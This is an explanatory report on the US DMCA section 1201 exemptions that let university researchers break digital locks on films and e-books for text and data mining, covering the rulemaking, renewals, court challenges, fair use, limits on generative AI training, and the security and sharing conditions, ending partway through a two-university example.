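# The US Copyright Exemption for Text and Data Mining Research under DMCA Section 1201

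## The ban on breaking digital locks and how exemptions are made

Section 1201 of US copyright law makes it illegal to break the digital locks on copyrighted works. Congress added it in 1998 through the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), partly to carry out two international treaties. Because the locks block lawful uses as well as unlawful ones, Congress also set up the triennial rulemaking, in which the Librarian of Congress decides which uses to exempt from the ban for the next three years. Since October 2021, two of these temporary exemptions, one for films and one for e-books, have covered text and data mining, which means analysing many works by computer to find patterns. They let researchers at nonprofit colleges and universities break the locks, subject to conditions on which works they open and how they secure the copies.

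### What the ban covers

Section 1201(a)(1) forbids anyone to "circumvent a technological measure that effectively controls access" to a copyrighted work. The U.S. Copyright Office's (2021) final rule creating the text and data mining exemptions sets out the statutory definitions of both parts of this phrase. To circumvent is to descramble or decrypt a work, or otherwise to avoid, bypass, remove, deactivate or impair the measure, without the copyright owner's authority. A measure "effectively controls access" if, in its ordinary operation, a person must supply information, or apply a process or treatment, with the owner's authority, to gain access to the work. Passwords fit this definition, as does DVD encryption, which a licensed player undoes with a key. The word "effectively" is a little misleading, because the definition depends on how the measure works in ordinary use, not on how hard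 it is to defeat. DVD encryption is therefore still an access control, even though free programs that decrypt DVDs have circulated since 1999.

Breaking a digital lock is itself the violation, whatever the person does afterwards. In an ordinary infringement case, the defendant can argue fair use, the US doctrine that permits some unlicensed uses of copyrighted works and that courts judge by four factors. But even when a use is fair, the unlocking that made it possible can still violate the ban, as the law-firm guide *The 2027 DMCA Section 1201 Rulemaking Is Underway* (2026) explains. Van der Sar gives an example in *Funimation Shutdown Fuels Push for DMCA Exemption to Legally Rip Anime Content*. When the anime service Funimation closed in April 2024, people who had bought its discs lost the digital copies that came with them. The films are still on the discs, but an owner who breaks the encryption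 to make a replacement copy breaks the law unless an exemption applies. A film scholar who buys 1,000 DVDs and wants a computer to measure the length of every shot has the same problem.

Under 17 U.S.C. 1203, a copyright owner who sues over circumvention can ask for statutory damages of $200 to $2,500 for each act without proving any actual loss. If a court counted each disc as one act, the damages for 1,000 DVDs would be between $200,000 and $2.5 million, even if the scholar never showed any part of the films to anyone. The court must waive damages against a nonprofit library, archive or educational institution that proves it did not know, and had no reason to know, that it was breaking the law. A university whose lawyers have studied the exemption and its limits would probably struggle to prove that.

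Congress wrote some permanent exemptions into section 1201 itself, including ones for encryption research, security testing, reverse engineering for interoperability and certain activities of nonprofit libraries. None mentions text and data mining, so researchers sought an exemption through the rulemaking.

The Librarian of Congress can grant exemptions from the ban on breaking digital locks, but not from Section 1201's separate bans on making or supplying tools or services for breaking them. An exemption therefore protects a researcher who decrypts a disc, but not a company that sells the decryption program, even if all its customers are exempt.

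### How the rulemaking works

The Register of Copyrights, who heads the US Copyright Office, runs the proceeding and recommends exemptions to the Librarian of Congress, who adopts them. Before recommending exemptions, the Register must consult the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an agency of the Commerce Department.

The U.S. Copyright Office's *Exemptions to Permit Circumvention of Access Controls on Copyrighted Works* (2026), the notice that opened the current cycle, describes each stage, starting with petitions. A petition for a new exemption can be very short. The Office wants to know which works would be used, on what devices or services, by whom, for what purpose, and what prevents that use now. Petitioners do not have to draft regulatory language, and the Office asks them to save their legal arguments and evidence for later. At this stage, the Register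 rejects only proposals that the statute rules out from the start.

The Office then sorts the petitions into classes and publishes a notice of proposed rulemaking, which starts three rounds of written comments. Supporters must submit their full case in the first round, and opponents respond in the second. The third round is for replies, and nobody may introduce new issues or evidence then or later. The Office next holds public hearings by video on whatever the written record has left unclear, and it may send participants follow-up questions, often about the wording of a possible exemption. It allows private meetings only after the hearings.

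The Register must consult NTIA, which gives its view of each proposal, but does not have to agree with it. NTIA tends to worry about how companies use locks. For example, NTIA (2024) criticized manufacturers who use access controls to hinder independent repair and software vendors who use them to resist research into flaws. The Register then sends the Librarian a written recommendation with proposed regulatory text, and the Librarian adopts a final rule. In the cycle that ended in 2021, which produced the text and data mining exemptions, the Office grouped 26 petitions for new or expanded exemptions into 17 classes and held seven days of hearings. NTIA delivered its formal views on 1 October 2021, and the rule took effect on 28 October. In the next cycle, the Office received about 50 submissions in response to the notice of proposed rulemaking and held only three days of hearings, according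 to the U.S. Copyright Office's *2024 Section 1201 Registers Recommendation* (2024).

### What a petitioner has to prove

In its 2021 rule, the U.S. Copyright Office summarized the minimum showing for an exemption as two requirements. The use that proponents want to make must be noninfringing or likely to be, and the ban on breaking access controls must already be harming that use or be likely to harm it within the next three years. Proponents must show both by a preponderance of the evidence, the ordinary standard in civil lawsuits, which means more likely than not. Because they carry the burden of proof, a thin record counts against them.

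The statute also requires the Librarian to weigh five factors:

1. the availability of copyrighted works for use;
2. the availability of works for nonprofit archival, preservation and educational purposes;
3. the effect of the ban on criticism, comment, news reporting, teaching, scholarship or research;
4. the effect of circumvention on the market for the works, or on their value;
5. any other factor that the Librarian considers appropriate.

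For text and data mining, the conflict is mostly between the third factor, the effect on scholarship, and the fourth, the effect on the market. Researchers can show that locks block scholarship, while studios and publishers can reply that unlocked copies might leak or replace a sale. As a compromise, the Office can narrow an exemption to limit harm to the market. An exemption must cover "a particular class of works", which the Office interprets as allowing it to narrow the class by type of use or user. The exemption for "literary works distributed electronically" therefore applies only to people at nonprofit colleges and universities who are doing scholarly research or teaching.

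### Renewal, and where the text and data mining exemptions stand

Every exemption lapses after three years. The law requires a fresh determination for each new period, so an earlier grant creates no presumption in favour of another. For a long time, petitioners had to build the whole case again. Since the rulemaking that ended in 2018, the Copyright Office has used streamlined renewal, in which it relies on the old record if nothing important has changed.

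A renewal petition is a form with room for a paragraph or two of explanation. The petitioner declares, from personal knowledge, that people still need the exemption and that neither the facts nor the law have materially changed. The petition can only request the existing text word for word, so anyone who wants broader terms must file a separate expansion petition. Opponents can remove an exemption from this renewal process with what the Office calls "meaningful opposition", which means evidence that the old record is no longer reliable. New case law, a new technology or a new business model would count, but speculation or a complaint that some user may be overstepping the exemption's terms would not.

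This is a low bar, and the Office has occasionally shown some impatience with it. In 2023 it remarked that the 2018 and 2021 petitions to renew an exemption for multimedia e-books were based on very similar accounts of one professor's e-book series. It suggested that next time the petitioners report on her progress or identify someone else using the exemption.

The text and data mining exemptions have been through this process once and are now going through it again. In the 2024 cycle, the organizations that license the encryption on DVDs and Blu-ray discs opposed renewal, arguing that licensed products for this kind of research had become available. The U.S. Copyright Office (2023) nevertheless announced that it would recommend renewing all but one of the existing exemptions. Authors Alliance, a nonprofit that had petitioned for the text and data mining exemptions, reported that both were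 among those the Office would recommend renewing. The Librarian renewed them in the final rule of 28 October 2024, which also changed some of their terms.

On 24 August 2026, Authors Alliance and the Library Copyright Alliance, a coalition of library associations, asked for another three years of the e-book exemption in their *Petition to Renew a Current Exemption Under 17 U.S.C. § 1201*. The petitioners concede that commercial products for text and data mining keep appearing, but say these do not include the full range of texts that researchers need. They add that the exemption already excludes collections licensed for this use, so the arrival of more such collections does not affect the case for renewal. They also swear that scanning printed books and converting the images to text remains a poor substitute for the source files. The petition's evidence of use is fairly general, which is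 enough for a streamlined renewal. It names Stanford, Berkeley, Chicago and Dartmouth as places where researchers rely on the exemption or have asked for guidance about it, but describes no individual project.

On 28 October 2026, the U.S. Copyright Office announced in *Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle* that the Register had reviewed 43 renewal petitions and intends to recommend readopting every current exemption except the one for repairing medical devices. Gayed (2026) reports in an investor newsletter, *The Copyright Office Renewed Every Repair Exemption but One*, that both text and data mining exemptions are on the list for renewal.

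Gayed also highlights the Office's reply to the Association of American Publishers, which had raised the use of unlocked works to train AI models. The Office wrote that "circumventing TPMs to compile AI model training data sets is permitted by the exemption" (TPMs are technological protection measures, or access controls). This permission is narrower than it sounds, because streamlined renewal does not change the exemption's text. Whoever compiles the data set must still be a researcher at a nonprofit institution, or someone working under that researcher's direction, and must do so for scholarly research and teaching, so the exemption does not help AI companies.

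The medical device exemption shows the kind of evidence that opponents of the text and data mining exemption would have needed. AdvaMed, a trade association of device makers, filed sworn declarations from industry executives and argued that servicing software and clinical software are different works behind different locks. The Office concluded that this evidence "may cast uncertainty on the current reliability of the existing administrative record" (quoted in Gayed). The medical device exemption now has to go through the full process, alongside proposals for new exemptions. By contrast, Weinberg, who filed the renewal request for the exemption for using third-party materials in 3D printers, reports in *Keep 3D Printers Unlocked* (2026) that nobody opposed it.

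The current cycle is running on almost the same schedule as the last one:

| Step | 2024 cycle | 2027 cycle |
|---|---|---|
| Office opens the proceeding | 8 June 2023 | 9 June 2026 |
| Last petitions due | 25 August 2023 | 24 August 2026 |
| Notice of proposed rulemaking | 19 October 2023 | 28 October 2026 |
| Supporters' comments due | 22 December 2023 | 7 December 2026 |
| Opponents' comments due | 20 February 2024 | 22 February 2027 |
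| Replies due | 19 March 2024 | 22 March 2027 |
| Hearings | 16–18 April 2024 | spring 2027 |
| Final rule | 28 October 2024 | expected October 2027 |

The comment rounds and hearings concern the ten classes of new or contested proposals, so the two text and data mining exemptions in their present form do not go through them. The exemptions still need the Register's formal recommendation and the Librarian's signature. If they receive both, they will run until October 2030.

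### Judicial review, and who may sign the next rule

Copyright owners can challenge an exemption in court, although this was unclear until recently. Two trade associations of device makers sued over the medical repair exemption under the Administrative Procedure Act (APA), the statute under which courts review federal agencies' rules. The district court dismissed the APA claims because it considered the Library of Congress part of "the Congress" and therefore not an agency, as the Stanford Copyright and Fair Use Center's *Medical Imaging & Technology Alliance v. Library of Congress* (2024) recounts. On 7 June 2024 the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, reversed the dismissal. Free State Foundation's *D.C. Circuit Affirms APA Reviewability of Copyright Exemptions Rules* (2024) gives the vote as 2–1.

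The device makers then lost on the merits. On 1 September 2026, the same appeals court held that the Librarian had not acted arbitrarily in adopting and renewing the exemption and had reasonably applied the fair use factors, according to the Stanford Copyright and Fair Use Center's *Medical Imaging & Technology Alliance v. Library of Congress* (2026). A publisher or studio could presumably challenge the text and data mining exemptions in the same way, and would face the same deferential standard.

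By law, the president appoints the Librarian with the Senate's consent, and the Librarian appoints the Register. SCOTUSblog reports that President Trump dismissed the Librarian, Carla Hayden, on 8 May 2025 and later named Todd Blanche, then the deputy attorney general, as acting Librarian. The administration also tried that month to remove the Register, Shira Perlmutter, and she sued. *Supreme Court Leaves in Place Injunction Preserving Register of Copyrights* (2026), by her lawyers at Munger, Tolles & Olson, gives her argument that only the Librarian can remove a Register and that Blanche was not lawfully the acting Librarian. The D.C. Circuit put her back in office while the case continues, and the Supreme Court left that order in place on 30 June 2026.

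Perlmutter is therefore still the Register for now. IPWatchdog's *SCOTUS Scraps Trump's Bid to Oust Perlmutter for Now* (2026) notes that the Supreme Court did not rule on the merits, and that its decision a day earlier in *Trump v. Slaughter*, which widened the president's power to remove officials, is likely to influence the outcome. The Librarian's post is the bigger uncertainty for the rulemaking, because the Librarian adopts the rule. In late 2025, KRDO reported, the Library's website listed Robert Newlen as acting Librarian while the Justice Department's briefs gave the title to Blanche. If that question is still open in October 2027, anyone unhappy with the new exemptions could easily argue that the wrong person signed them.

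Congress could also reorganize the offices before then. In June 2026 the House passed H.R. 6028, a bill that would end the Library's supervision of the Copyright Office, transfer several powers to the Register, and have the president appoint the Register with Senate confirmation. *Congress Just Rushed Through a Disastrous Copyright Office Overhaul* (Mullin, 2026), written for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, argues that the Senate should reject the bill because it would make the Office more political.

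## Who may unlock which works, and why the Office considers the research lawful

### The petitions and the research behind them

Authors Alliance, the Library Copyright Alliance and the American Association of University Professors had petitioned for both exemptions by early September 2020 (Authors Alliance, 2020). Scholars sent letters about projects they could not carry out, and the U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 1201 Rulemaking* (2021), the Register's recommendation to the Librarian, describes several of these projects. Dan Sinykin, an English professor at Emory University, wanted to know how fiction changed as conglomerates took over US publishing, which meant assembling novels from the 1950s to 2020. Eric Hoyt, who teaches media production at the University of Wisconsin-Madison, wanted to trace film and television styles through framing, shot length, colour, brightness and contrast.

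The petitioners argued that researchers had done little text and data mining on films, and that their work on literature mostly stayed within the public domain, which in 2020 meant books published before 1925. Authors Alliance's *Letters of Support* (2020) quotes a teacher whose students design their own experiments on the variety of words in a text. The teacher estimates that 90% of them ask about contemporary literature, run into e-book encryption and "glumly accept" older substitutes. Another respondent complained that relying on pre-1925 texts kept women and authors of colour out of digital humanities classes. Authors Alliance's *Hearing on New 1201 Exemption to Enable Text and Data Mining Research* (2021) adds that some researchers had shrunk their data sets or abandoned projects. All of this evidence comes from people who wanted the exemption, and it does not show how many projects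 the ban stopped, although a scholar of recent fiction clearly cannot use books from 1920 instead.

Opponents replied that researchers had other ways to get the data. For books, they pointed to HathiTrust, a digital library that research libraries built by pooling scans of their collections. Only member institutions can use it, and even libraries with the smallest budgets paid an average of $7,146 a year. Researchers have to work on HathiTrust's own servers, which have limited processing power. The collection is also much stronger in academic monographs than in romance or science fiction. Scanning printed books requires cutting off the bindings, running text recognition and correcting the errors. No comparable library existed for films, and screen capture lowers the picture quality. The Register concluded that none of these was a workable alternative.

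### What researchers have done with the exemptions

The film exemption has led to at least two large published studies, both led by David Bamman of the University of California, Berkeley, who testified for it in 2021. For *Measuring diversity in Hollywood through the large-scale computational analysis of film* (2024), Bamman, Samberg and colleagues digitized 2,307 films, made up of the top 50 at the US box office for each year from 1980 to 2022 plus award nominees. They used face recognition software to measure how long each actor was on screen. They took the actors' gender from Wikidata and surveyed people about how they perceived the actors' race or ethnicity.

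Women made up a steady 25% of what viewers saw between 1980 and 2010, and around 40% in 2022, according to *UC Berkeley researchers confirm Hollywood is getting more diverse* (2024), the university's press release. Casts also became more racially diverse after 2010. Every group except white men still had a smaller presence in leading roles than in other roles. This pattern was easy to miss in earlier studies, in which people watched the films and counted mostly the leads by hand.

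In a second, larger study, *Measuring the evolution of camera distance across a century of film*, Bamman, Cooper and colleagues (2026) bought and unlocked 5,205 films shown in cinemas between 1922 and 2025 to measure how close the camera seems to be to its subject. By comparison, a standard account of classical Hollywood style is based on 100 films, about 0.3% of the features released in the US over the period it covers. The team labelled clips of up to a minute from 412 films and trained an image model to reproduce the labels. The model's distance category matched the human annotators' 68.9% of the time and was within one category of it 95.6% of the time.

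Medium close-ups, which show a person from roughly the shoulders up, more than doubled between 1950 and 1975, as television spread through American homes. The timing fits an old argument that directors began shooting for the small screen, though Bamman and colleagues do not claim to have shown that television caused the change. They found no significant change after people began watching films on smartphones. They also found that women appear in medium close-ups 20% more often than men, despite having much less screen time overall.

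The U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 1201 Rulemaking* (2024) mentions a team at Temple University that used the exemption to analyse banned books in the 21st century. Alex Wermer-Colan, who wrote to the Office about the project, said that preparing the data cost tens of thousands of dollars, on top of the price of the e-books.

### Which people, works and copies qualify

The petitioners first asked for an exemption for researchers in general and expected it to cover commercial uses. After opponents objected, the petitioners limited their request to noncommercial work by people at nonprofit libraries, archives, museums and institutions of higher education. The Register then excluded libraries, archives and museums that don't belong to a college or university. All the proposed projects had come from higher education, and she had no evidence that the excluded institutions would do this research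 or could keep a large corpus secure.

The person who breaks the lock must be a researcher affiliated with a nonprofit institution of higher education, or a student or IT staff member acting at that researcher's direction. The institution must be accredited, have legal authority to teach at this level and admit students who have finished secondary school. It must also award bachelor's degrees or offer at least two years of study that count towards one, which means many community colleges qualify. For-profit universities, companies, journalists and independent scholars do not qualify, even if their project is academic.

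The film exemption covers DVDs and Blu-ray discs with the standard encryption, and films available for digital download. The petitioners had asked for it to cover films obtained through any locked "digital transmission", which could have included streaming. The adopted text excludes series that exist only on a streaming service, which is a growing gap for anyone who studies recent television.

The book exemption covers literary works distributed electronically, except computer programs and compilations made specifically for text and data mining. Excluding those compilations protects the publishers' most direct market, because a university cannot use the exemption to get around the locks on a mining database it has bought.

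The institution must have acquired each copy lawfully, and must either own it or hold a licence with no time limit on access. A professor's own DVDs do not qualify unless the university acquires them. Rented and borrowed discs do not qualify either, nor does an e-book under a library licence that expires after two years. This may be the hardest condition to meet for e-books, because publishers often license them to libraries instead of selling them. The exemption does not override other laws, so if a licence forbids decryption or data mining, the publisher could presumably still sue for breach of contract.

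Finally, the researcher must break the lock "solely" to carry out text and data mining for scholarly research and teaching. The exemption does not protect someone who unlocks a film to watch it on a tablet, even if the film is also in a research corpus.

### The fair use analysis

An exemption requires a use that is likely to be noninfringing, so the Register had to predict how a court would apply the four fair use factors. But under the statute, an exemption is a defence only to a claim that someone broke an access control. A publisher could still sue a university for infringing copyright by copying the books, and the university would then have to argue fair use itself.

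The petitioners relied on two decisions of the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court in New York. In *Authors Guild v. HathiTrust* (2014), the court held that libraries could copy whole books to build a searchable database. For the books at issue, a search returned page numbers and the number of matches, but no text. In *Authors Guild v. Google* (2015), the court approved Google's scanning of library books for a search engine that displayed short snippets and for a tool that charted how often words appeared over time. Both projects gave people information about books without giving them a substitute for the books.

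Opponents answered that those books had no digital locks, and that fair use depends on the facts of each case. They also cited *Fox News v. TVEyes* (2018), in which the same court ruled against a service that let customers search television broadcasts and watch clips of up to ten minutes. The U.S. Copyright Office agreed that no court had declared all text and data mining fair use. It took three considerations from the cases: whether the copying serves a new purpose, how much of the work people can see, and how well the copies are secured. NTIA thought TVEyes was quite different because its customers could watch almost all of Fox's programming, while only researchers and people checking their work would see the films in a corpus.

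On the first factor, the purpose and character of the use, the Register found the research noncommercial and probably transformative, meaning that it uses the works for a new purpose. Sinykin, for example, would count and compare features across thousands of novels that were written to tell stories. The petitioners at first said that researchers would not view the works in a corpus, but after the hearing they said that researchers must view them to check their results. This complicated their argument, and the Register accepted such viewing only with a limit.

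The second factor, the nature of the work, counted against fair use because novels and films are creative, but she gave it little weight. On the third factor, the amount copied, she considered it reasonable for researchers to copy entire works because a computer can analyse only the parts they copy.

The main dispute was about the fourth factor, the effect on the market. The research findings do not replace the works, since a table of a film's shot lengths is no substitute for watching it. The Register thought that the unlocked copies would not replace the works either, as long as researchers did not use the copies for ordinary reading or watching. But leaks were a concern, because a corpus might hold thousands of unprotected works and both Second Circuit decisions had relied on strong security. She wrote that the petitioners had not shown that this factor favoured them, and found the use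 as a whole likely to be fair only with the limits she added.

The Association of American Publishers (AAP) argued that the exemption would also harm a market for licences to mine texts, which it called "nascent, but growing". Its main example was RightFind, a service that licenses the full text of journal articles. The petitioners replied that nobody was offering such licences for the popular fiction and films they wanted. They added that if a merely possible market were enough to defeat fair use, copyright owners could block research by never offering a licence.

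The Register sided with the researchers, relying on *HathiTrust*, where the court held that lost licence fees count against fair use only when the use substitutes for the original. By 2024 the AAP was calling the licensing market "rapidly developing" and cited press reports of two deals for generative AI. The Copyright Office replied that RightFind still covered too little and that such deals would not meet the needs of the research projects at issue. That reply will weaken if publishers start licensing current fiction to scholars at reasonable prices. The legal argument from *HathiTrust* would still apply, although the decision binds only federal courts within the Second Circuit.

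In between, the Supreme Court changed how courts apply the first factor. *Andy Warhol Foundation v. Goldsmith* (2023) concerned a magazine's use of a Warhol portrait of the musician Prince based on a photograph by Lynn Goldsmith. The Court ruled for Goldsmith on this factor because the portrait and the photograph served much the same commercial purpose, illustrating magazine stories about Prince, and a new style or meaning was not enough. Courts must now ask how far the purposes differ and weigh the difference against the commercial nature of the use.

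The Register checked her 2021 analysis against *Warhol* and kept it. This seems right, because the decision is mostly a risk for people who make new works that compete with the old ones, whereas text and data mining is noncommercial and has a clearly different purpose.

### Generative AI training

In the 2024 cycle, the AAP argued that unless the exemption clearly excluded AI training, people could use unlocked books to train generative AI. It suspected that some already were, and worried that universities would pass their research data to companies. The film, music and news media trade associations said the term "computational research" was too vague to separate scholarship from AI development. The opponents did not want the rulemaking to settle whether such training was lawful, since courts had not yet decided.

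The researchers feared that a badly drafted ban on "generative AI" tools could cover their own work. Bamman described using a model that predicts the next word in a sentence to measure how predictable a novel is. Chatbots also produce text by predicting the next word, so such a ban could easily have prohibited his project. John Bell of Dartmouth College gave the example of software that infers depth from a flat film image to work out where people are standing. NTIA agreed and saw no need to restrict AI tools. It warned against confusing the research with popular AI services merely because the programs have some technical similarities.

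The Register limited the exemption by purpose. Researchers may use any tool, including AI, to study the works in a corpus, but they may not break digital locks to compile training data for developing generative AI models and systems, or reuse an existing corpus for that. She left open whether such training might be fair use.

She also added no AI-specific wording to the regulation, so this limit appears only in her explanation of what "text and data mining" for "scholarly research and teaching" means. Bamman's shot classifier is clearly allowed. It is less clear whether a literary scholar may train a small generative model on 1950s novels purely to study their style. The 2024 explanation seems to rule this out, but in October 2026 the Office told the AAP that the exemption permits compiling training data, and it made no exception for generative models. A cautious university would probably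 follow the 2024 wording.

In May 2025, the Office addressed fair use in a separate pre-publication report on generative AI training. It did not reach a single answer for all training. It considers noncommercial research likely to be fair if the resulting system does not reproduce parts of the works, which supports the reasoning behind the exemptions. But it also counts lost licence fees against fair use where licences are available or feasible, which is closer to the AAP's position than the 2021 analysis was.

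Trial judges also split in 2025 on whether losing the chance to sell training licences counts as market harm. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, Judge William Alsup held that training a language model on books was fair use, but that building a permanent library of pirated copies was not. In *Kadrey v. Meta*, Judge Vince Chhabria also ruled for the developer, largely because the authors had too little evidence of market harm, but he warned that a flood of AI-written books could change the result in other cases. Both judges refused to count lost licensing opportunities. Judge Stephanos Bibas did count harm to a potential market for training data in *Thomson Reuters v. Ross*, where a company had copied a competitor's legal summaries to train its own search tool. The Third Circuit, the federal appeals court in Philadelphia, agreed to review that ruling.

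Scholars who mine texts have a stronger case than any of these companies because they sell nothing and their findings don't compete with the books. Their case is weakest on licensing. If appeals courts follow Bibas on potential markets, the AAP could argue that the Register's reading of *HathiTrust* is out of date, and it would no longer need to show that people read statistical studies instead of novels.

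## Security, viewing and sharing: the 2021 conditions and the 2024 changes

The Register accepted text and data mining as fair use only if universities kept the unlocked copies secure and limited who could view and use them. In 2021 she wrote these requirements into the exemptions as three conditions. In 2024, after complaints from both researchers and copyright owners, she recommended changing all three. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Final Rule Published in Ninth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding* (2024) confirms that the Librarian adopted her recommendation in full.

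### Securing the copies

In 2021 the petitioners proposed that universities use "reasonable" security measures, while copyright owners wanted specific ones. Because of the risk of leaks, the Register would not let researchers choose their own measures, but neither side had given her enough evidence to list the measures to require.

She therefore allowed a university to use security measures it had agreed on with the copyright owners or, if there was no agreement, the measures it used for its own highly confidential information. The second option resembles Google's practice in *Authors Guild v. Google*, where the court noted that Google guarded its book scans as carefully as its own confidential information.

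The 2024 text keeps both standards, with small changes. An agreement must now include "all" interested copyright owners, and a university may use its own standard whether or not an agreement exists. In practice, universities use their own standard. Getting every owner of several thousand films to agree would be very hard, and nobody in the 2024 proceeding mentioned an agreement of any kind.

The petitioners gave the U.S. Copyright Office examples of how institutions protect their data. The University of California, Berkeley, keeps its servers on isolated networks with intrusion detection, logging and very restrictive firewalls. Bowdoin College, a small college in Maine, has its own staff and outsiders audit its network every year against a federal cybersecurity framework. Other institutions use storage they built for patient records.

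Under this standard, the same films can get very different protection depending on whether a university has a hospital. *Text and Data Mining under U.S. Copyright Law* (Howard-Sukhil, 2024) reports interviews that Authors Alliance held with about 40 scholars and library staff. At a small college, the most sensitive data may be student records, which many employees can open. A university with a hospital may have to protect copies of DVDs as strictly as medical files. One researcher said that getting approval to work in such a system could take a semester, and that people then couldn't install the software they needed.

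### The trade associations' letters

The 2021 exemptions let a copyright owner whose work was in a corpus ask about the security measures. During the 2024 proceeding, the AAP and the Motion Picture Association (MPA), which represents the big film studios, sent such requests to researchers and universities. According to Howard-Sukhil, the AAP asked for details of staff training, contracts and intrusion alarms for every text and data mining project, and gave recipients two weeks to reply.

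The AAP complained that none of the ten institutions it contacted had confirmed having safeguards in place. The University of Virginia replied that it knew of no such corpus on its campus. Emory University replied that the MPA had not named any work that it owned or any work in an Emory corpus. The petitioners added that the letters were poorly targeted, since the MPA had written to people who studied books, the AAP had written to people who studied films, and some letters had gone to supporters who did not use the exemption at all. NTIA called the "timing, targeting, and tenor" of the requests "disturbing".

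The replies are weak evidence of poor security, because the 2021 text gave the right to ask only to copyright owners, not to their associations. Still, the owners had a real problem, because they could ask only about a corpus that contained their work and often could not find out which ones did.

The petitioners testified that they knew of no breach of any research corpus, and the Register found no evidence of one in the record. That is somewhat reassuring after three years of use. However, the exemptions do not require universities to report breaches, so a small leak could go unnoticed.

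The Register made three changes in response:

- Trade associations may now ask on behalf of the owners they represent. She expected this to save universities work, because an association that could not ask might tell its members to write individually, and hundreds of letters could follow.
- A university must answer whichever security standard it uses. Before, it had to answer only if it relied on its own. If it has an agreement with some owners, it must say so but can keep the terms private.
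- A reasonable belief that the work is in the corpus is enough.

The last condition will often be easy to meet. Bamman's study of diversity in Hollywood relied mainly on box-office hits, so any major studio could reasonably believe that its films were in the corpus.

Requests must still be reasonable. The Register suggested that a two-week deadline might be unreasonable, as might a request from an association of book authors about a film project. Both examples look like criticism of the 2024 letters. A university has to describe only "the nature" of its measures, and the text does not require it to provide a list of titles.

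Howard-Sukhil worries that owners could abuse such a low threshold. She also notes that the wording refers to a trade association representing "such author", although a company usually owns a film's copyright. A university could try to refuse the MPA on this ground, but the Register's explanation plainly covers associations of copyright owners, so the wording was probably a drafting slip.

### Viewing the works

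Under the 2021 text, the person who bypassed a work's digital lock could view the work only to verify the research findings. The text did not make clear what rule applied to everyone else on the project. The limit also suited the research poorly, because researchers often need to look at the works early on, before they have findings to verify.

Emily Sherwood of the University of Rochester gave the example of measuring how early films and television portrayed LGBTQ people. Somebody has to watch the films, because the dialogue may never mention a character's identity. Howard-Sukhil had tagged events in literary texts by hand, because deciding what is happening in a passage takes judgement. Quinn Dombrowski of the Association for Computers and the Humanities said that researchers have to look at converted books to check that the software formatted them correctly. Dombrowski added that some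 questions, such as how different genres use italics, would not occur to anyone who saw only plain text.

Opponents argued that a person who watches a film to annotate it is still watching the film, and that the annotations could infringe copyright as unauthorized adaptations. The AAP wanted to tighten the rule so that researchers could view works only to verify *statistical* findings. It also wanted to define text and data mining as algorithmic work that produces only statistics, which would have excluded Sherwood's project.

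The Register decided that the 2021 limit was too strict. Since October 2024, anyone who breaks the digital locks or carries out the research or teaching may view the works "solely to conduct text and data mining research or teaching". Her main example of permitted viewing is annotation. In Bamman and colleagues' study of camera distance, for example, people had to label film clips before there were any findings to verify.

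Researchers still may not view a work for its expressive value, which roughly means watching or reading it for its own sake. This rule is hard to enforce because it depends on the viewer's purpose. A student who tags every scene of a film sees as much of it as someone who watches it for fun, and the tags may be the only evidence that the student was doing research.

### Sharing a corpus

In 2021 the Register let researchers at other institutions use a corpus only to collaborate on the research or replicate it. Scholars were unsure what counted as collaboration. Mark Algee-Hewitt of Stanford described collaborations ranging from formal grant projects to conversations at conferences, and said his group had become "exceptionally cautious" about sharing copyrighted material with anyone.

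The Register replied in 2024 that collaboration had meant working on the same research project and that the 2021 exemptions had never allowed universities to send each other copies. Her own 2021 recommendation, however, had described decrypted copies circulating to other institutions. She acknowledged the passage in a footnote and said that the narrower reading was more reasonable.

Outsiders with their own research questions were therefore shut out. Hoyt Long of the University of Chicago wrote that his lab had built a large collection of US fiction and another of novels by African American writers. Scholars elsewhere constantly asked to use them, for example to study metaphor or the representation of climate in novels, but the lab lacked the expertise and staff to join all these projects.

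The petitioners asked for permission to "share" corpora for independent research, and explained at the hearing that this could mean two things, which the Register called access and distribution. She allowed access, which means giving outside researchers credentials to use a corpus on the host university's own servers, but refused distribution, which means sending them a copy.

Researchers at other nonprofit colleges and universities may now log in to a host institution's corpus for their own text and data mining research or teaching, as long as the host requires authenticated credentials and a secure connection. Authors Alliance's *The DMCA 1201 Rulemaking* (2024) notes that these researchers' institutions do not have to own the works. The host remains responsible for security. A researcher who changes jobs can also keep using a corpus at the old university if that university agrees and still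 hosts it.

The Register's example of access was a film corpus at the University of Rochester, whose library runs Mediate, a platform on which researchers attach time-stamped annotations to videos. Outside researchers have to request access to the platform and then get an invitation to a particular research group, and they cannot download anything. If they need only five of the corpus's 70 or so films, Rochester can set up a separate group for those five.

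### Why the Register refused to allow copies

The Register concluded that distribution was probably not fair use, mainly because of the risk of piracy. If one university sent a corpus to another, it was unclear who would make sure the recipient protected it. The petitioners said that both universities would be responsible, but gave no practical details. They also relied on general standards for transferring sensitive data, which the Register found too vague. Their proposal didn't limit how many institutions could receive a corpus or stop recipients from passing it on. The Register agreed with the film, music and news media associations that later recipients would know less about the rules and have less reason to follow them.

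NTIA disagreed. It supported what it called a "relatively modest expansion" that would let universities send each other corpora, as long as the recipients also followed the exemption's rules, including the one on lawfully acquired copies.

The Register also doubted that the ban on breaking digital locks was the real reason other universities did not build their own corpora. Allison Cooper of Bowdoin reported that her project spent only $6,500 of a $100,000 grant on buying and unlocking DVDs. Most of the grant paid people to assemble a collection of close-up clips. John Bell of Dartmouth said a one-year grant went mostly toward setting up a computing environment that complied with the exemption, extracting films from discs and organizing them. The petitioners had submitted detailed examples of how researchers prepare a corpus, but these used public-domain works and so could not show what unlocking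 costs.

The cost evidence is more mixed than her conclusion suggests. Bell spent some time getting films off locked discs and meeting the exemption's conditions. Rachael Samberg and Timothy Vollmer of Berkeley said that they had to spend a significant share of their grant paying students to unlock works and check the results, and that another university would spend thousands of dollars repeating this work.

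The Register allowed access because she accepted that the exemptions' own restrictions were also holding back lawful research. Those restrictions prevent distribution too, but she refused to allow it because she thought it would probably infringe copyright, a conclusion that rested on the risk of piracy. Cost therefore does not explain why she treated the two differently, and a future petition for distribution would need a convincing security plan more than better figures on cost.

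### One corpus and two universities

Suppose University A buys and unlocks 1,000 films to measure the length of every shot, and a historian at University B wants to use the same films to count how often characters smoke. Under the 2021 rules, A could let her use the corpus only if she joined the shot-length project or replicated it. For her own study, B had to buy, unlock and prepare the films again.

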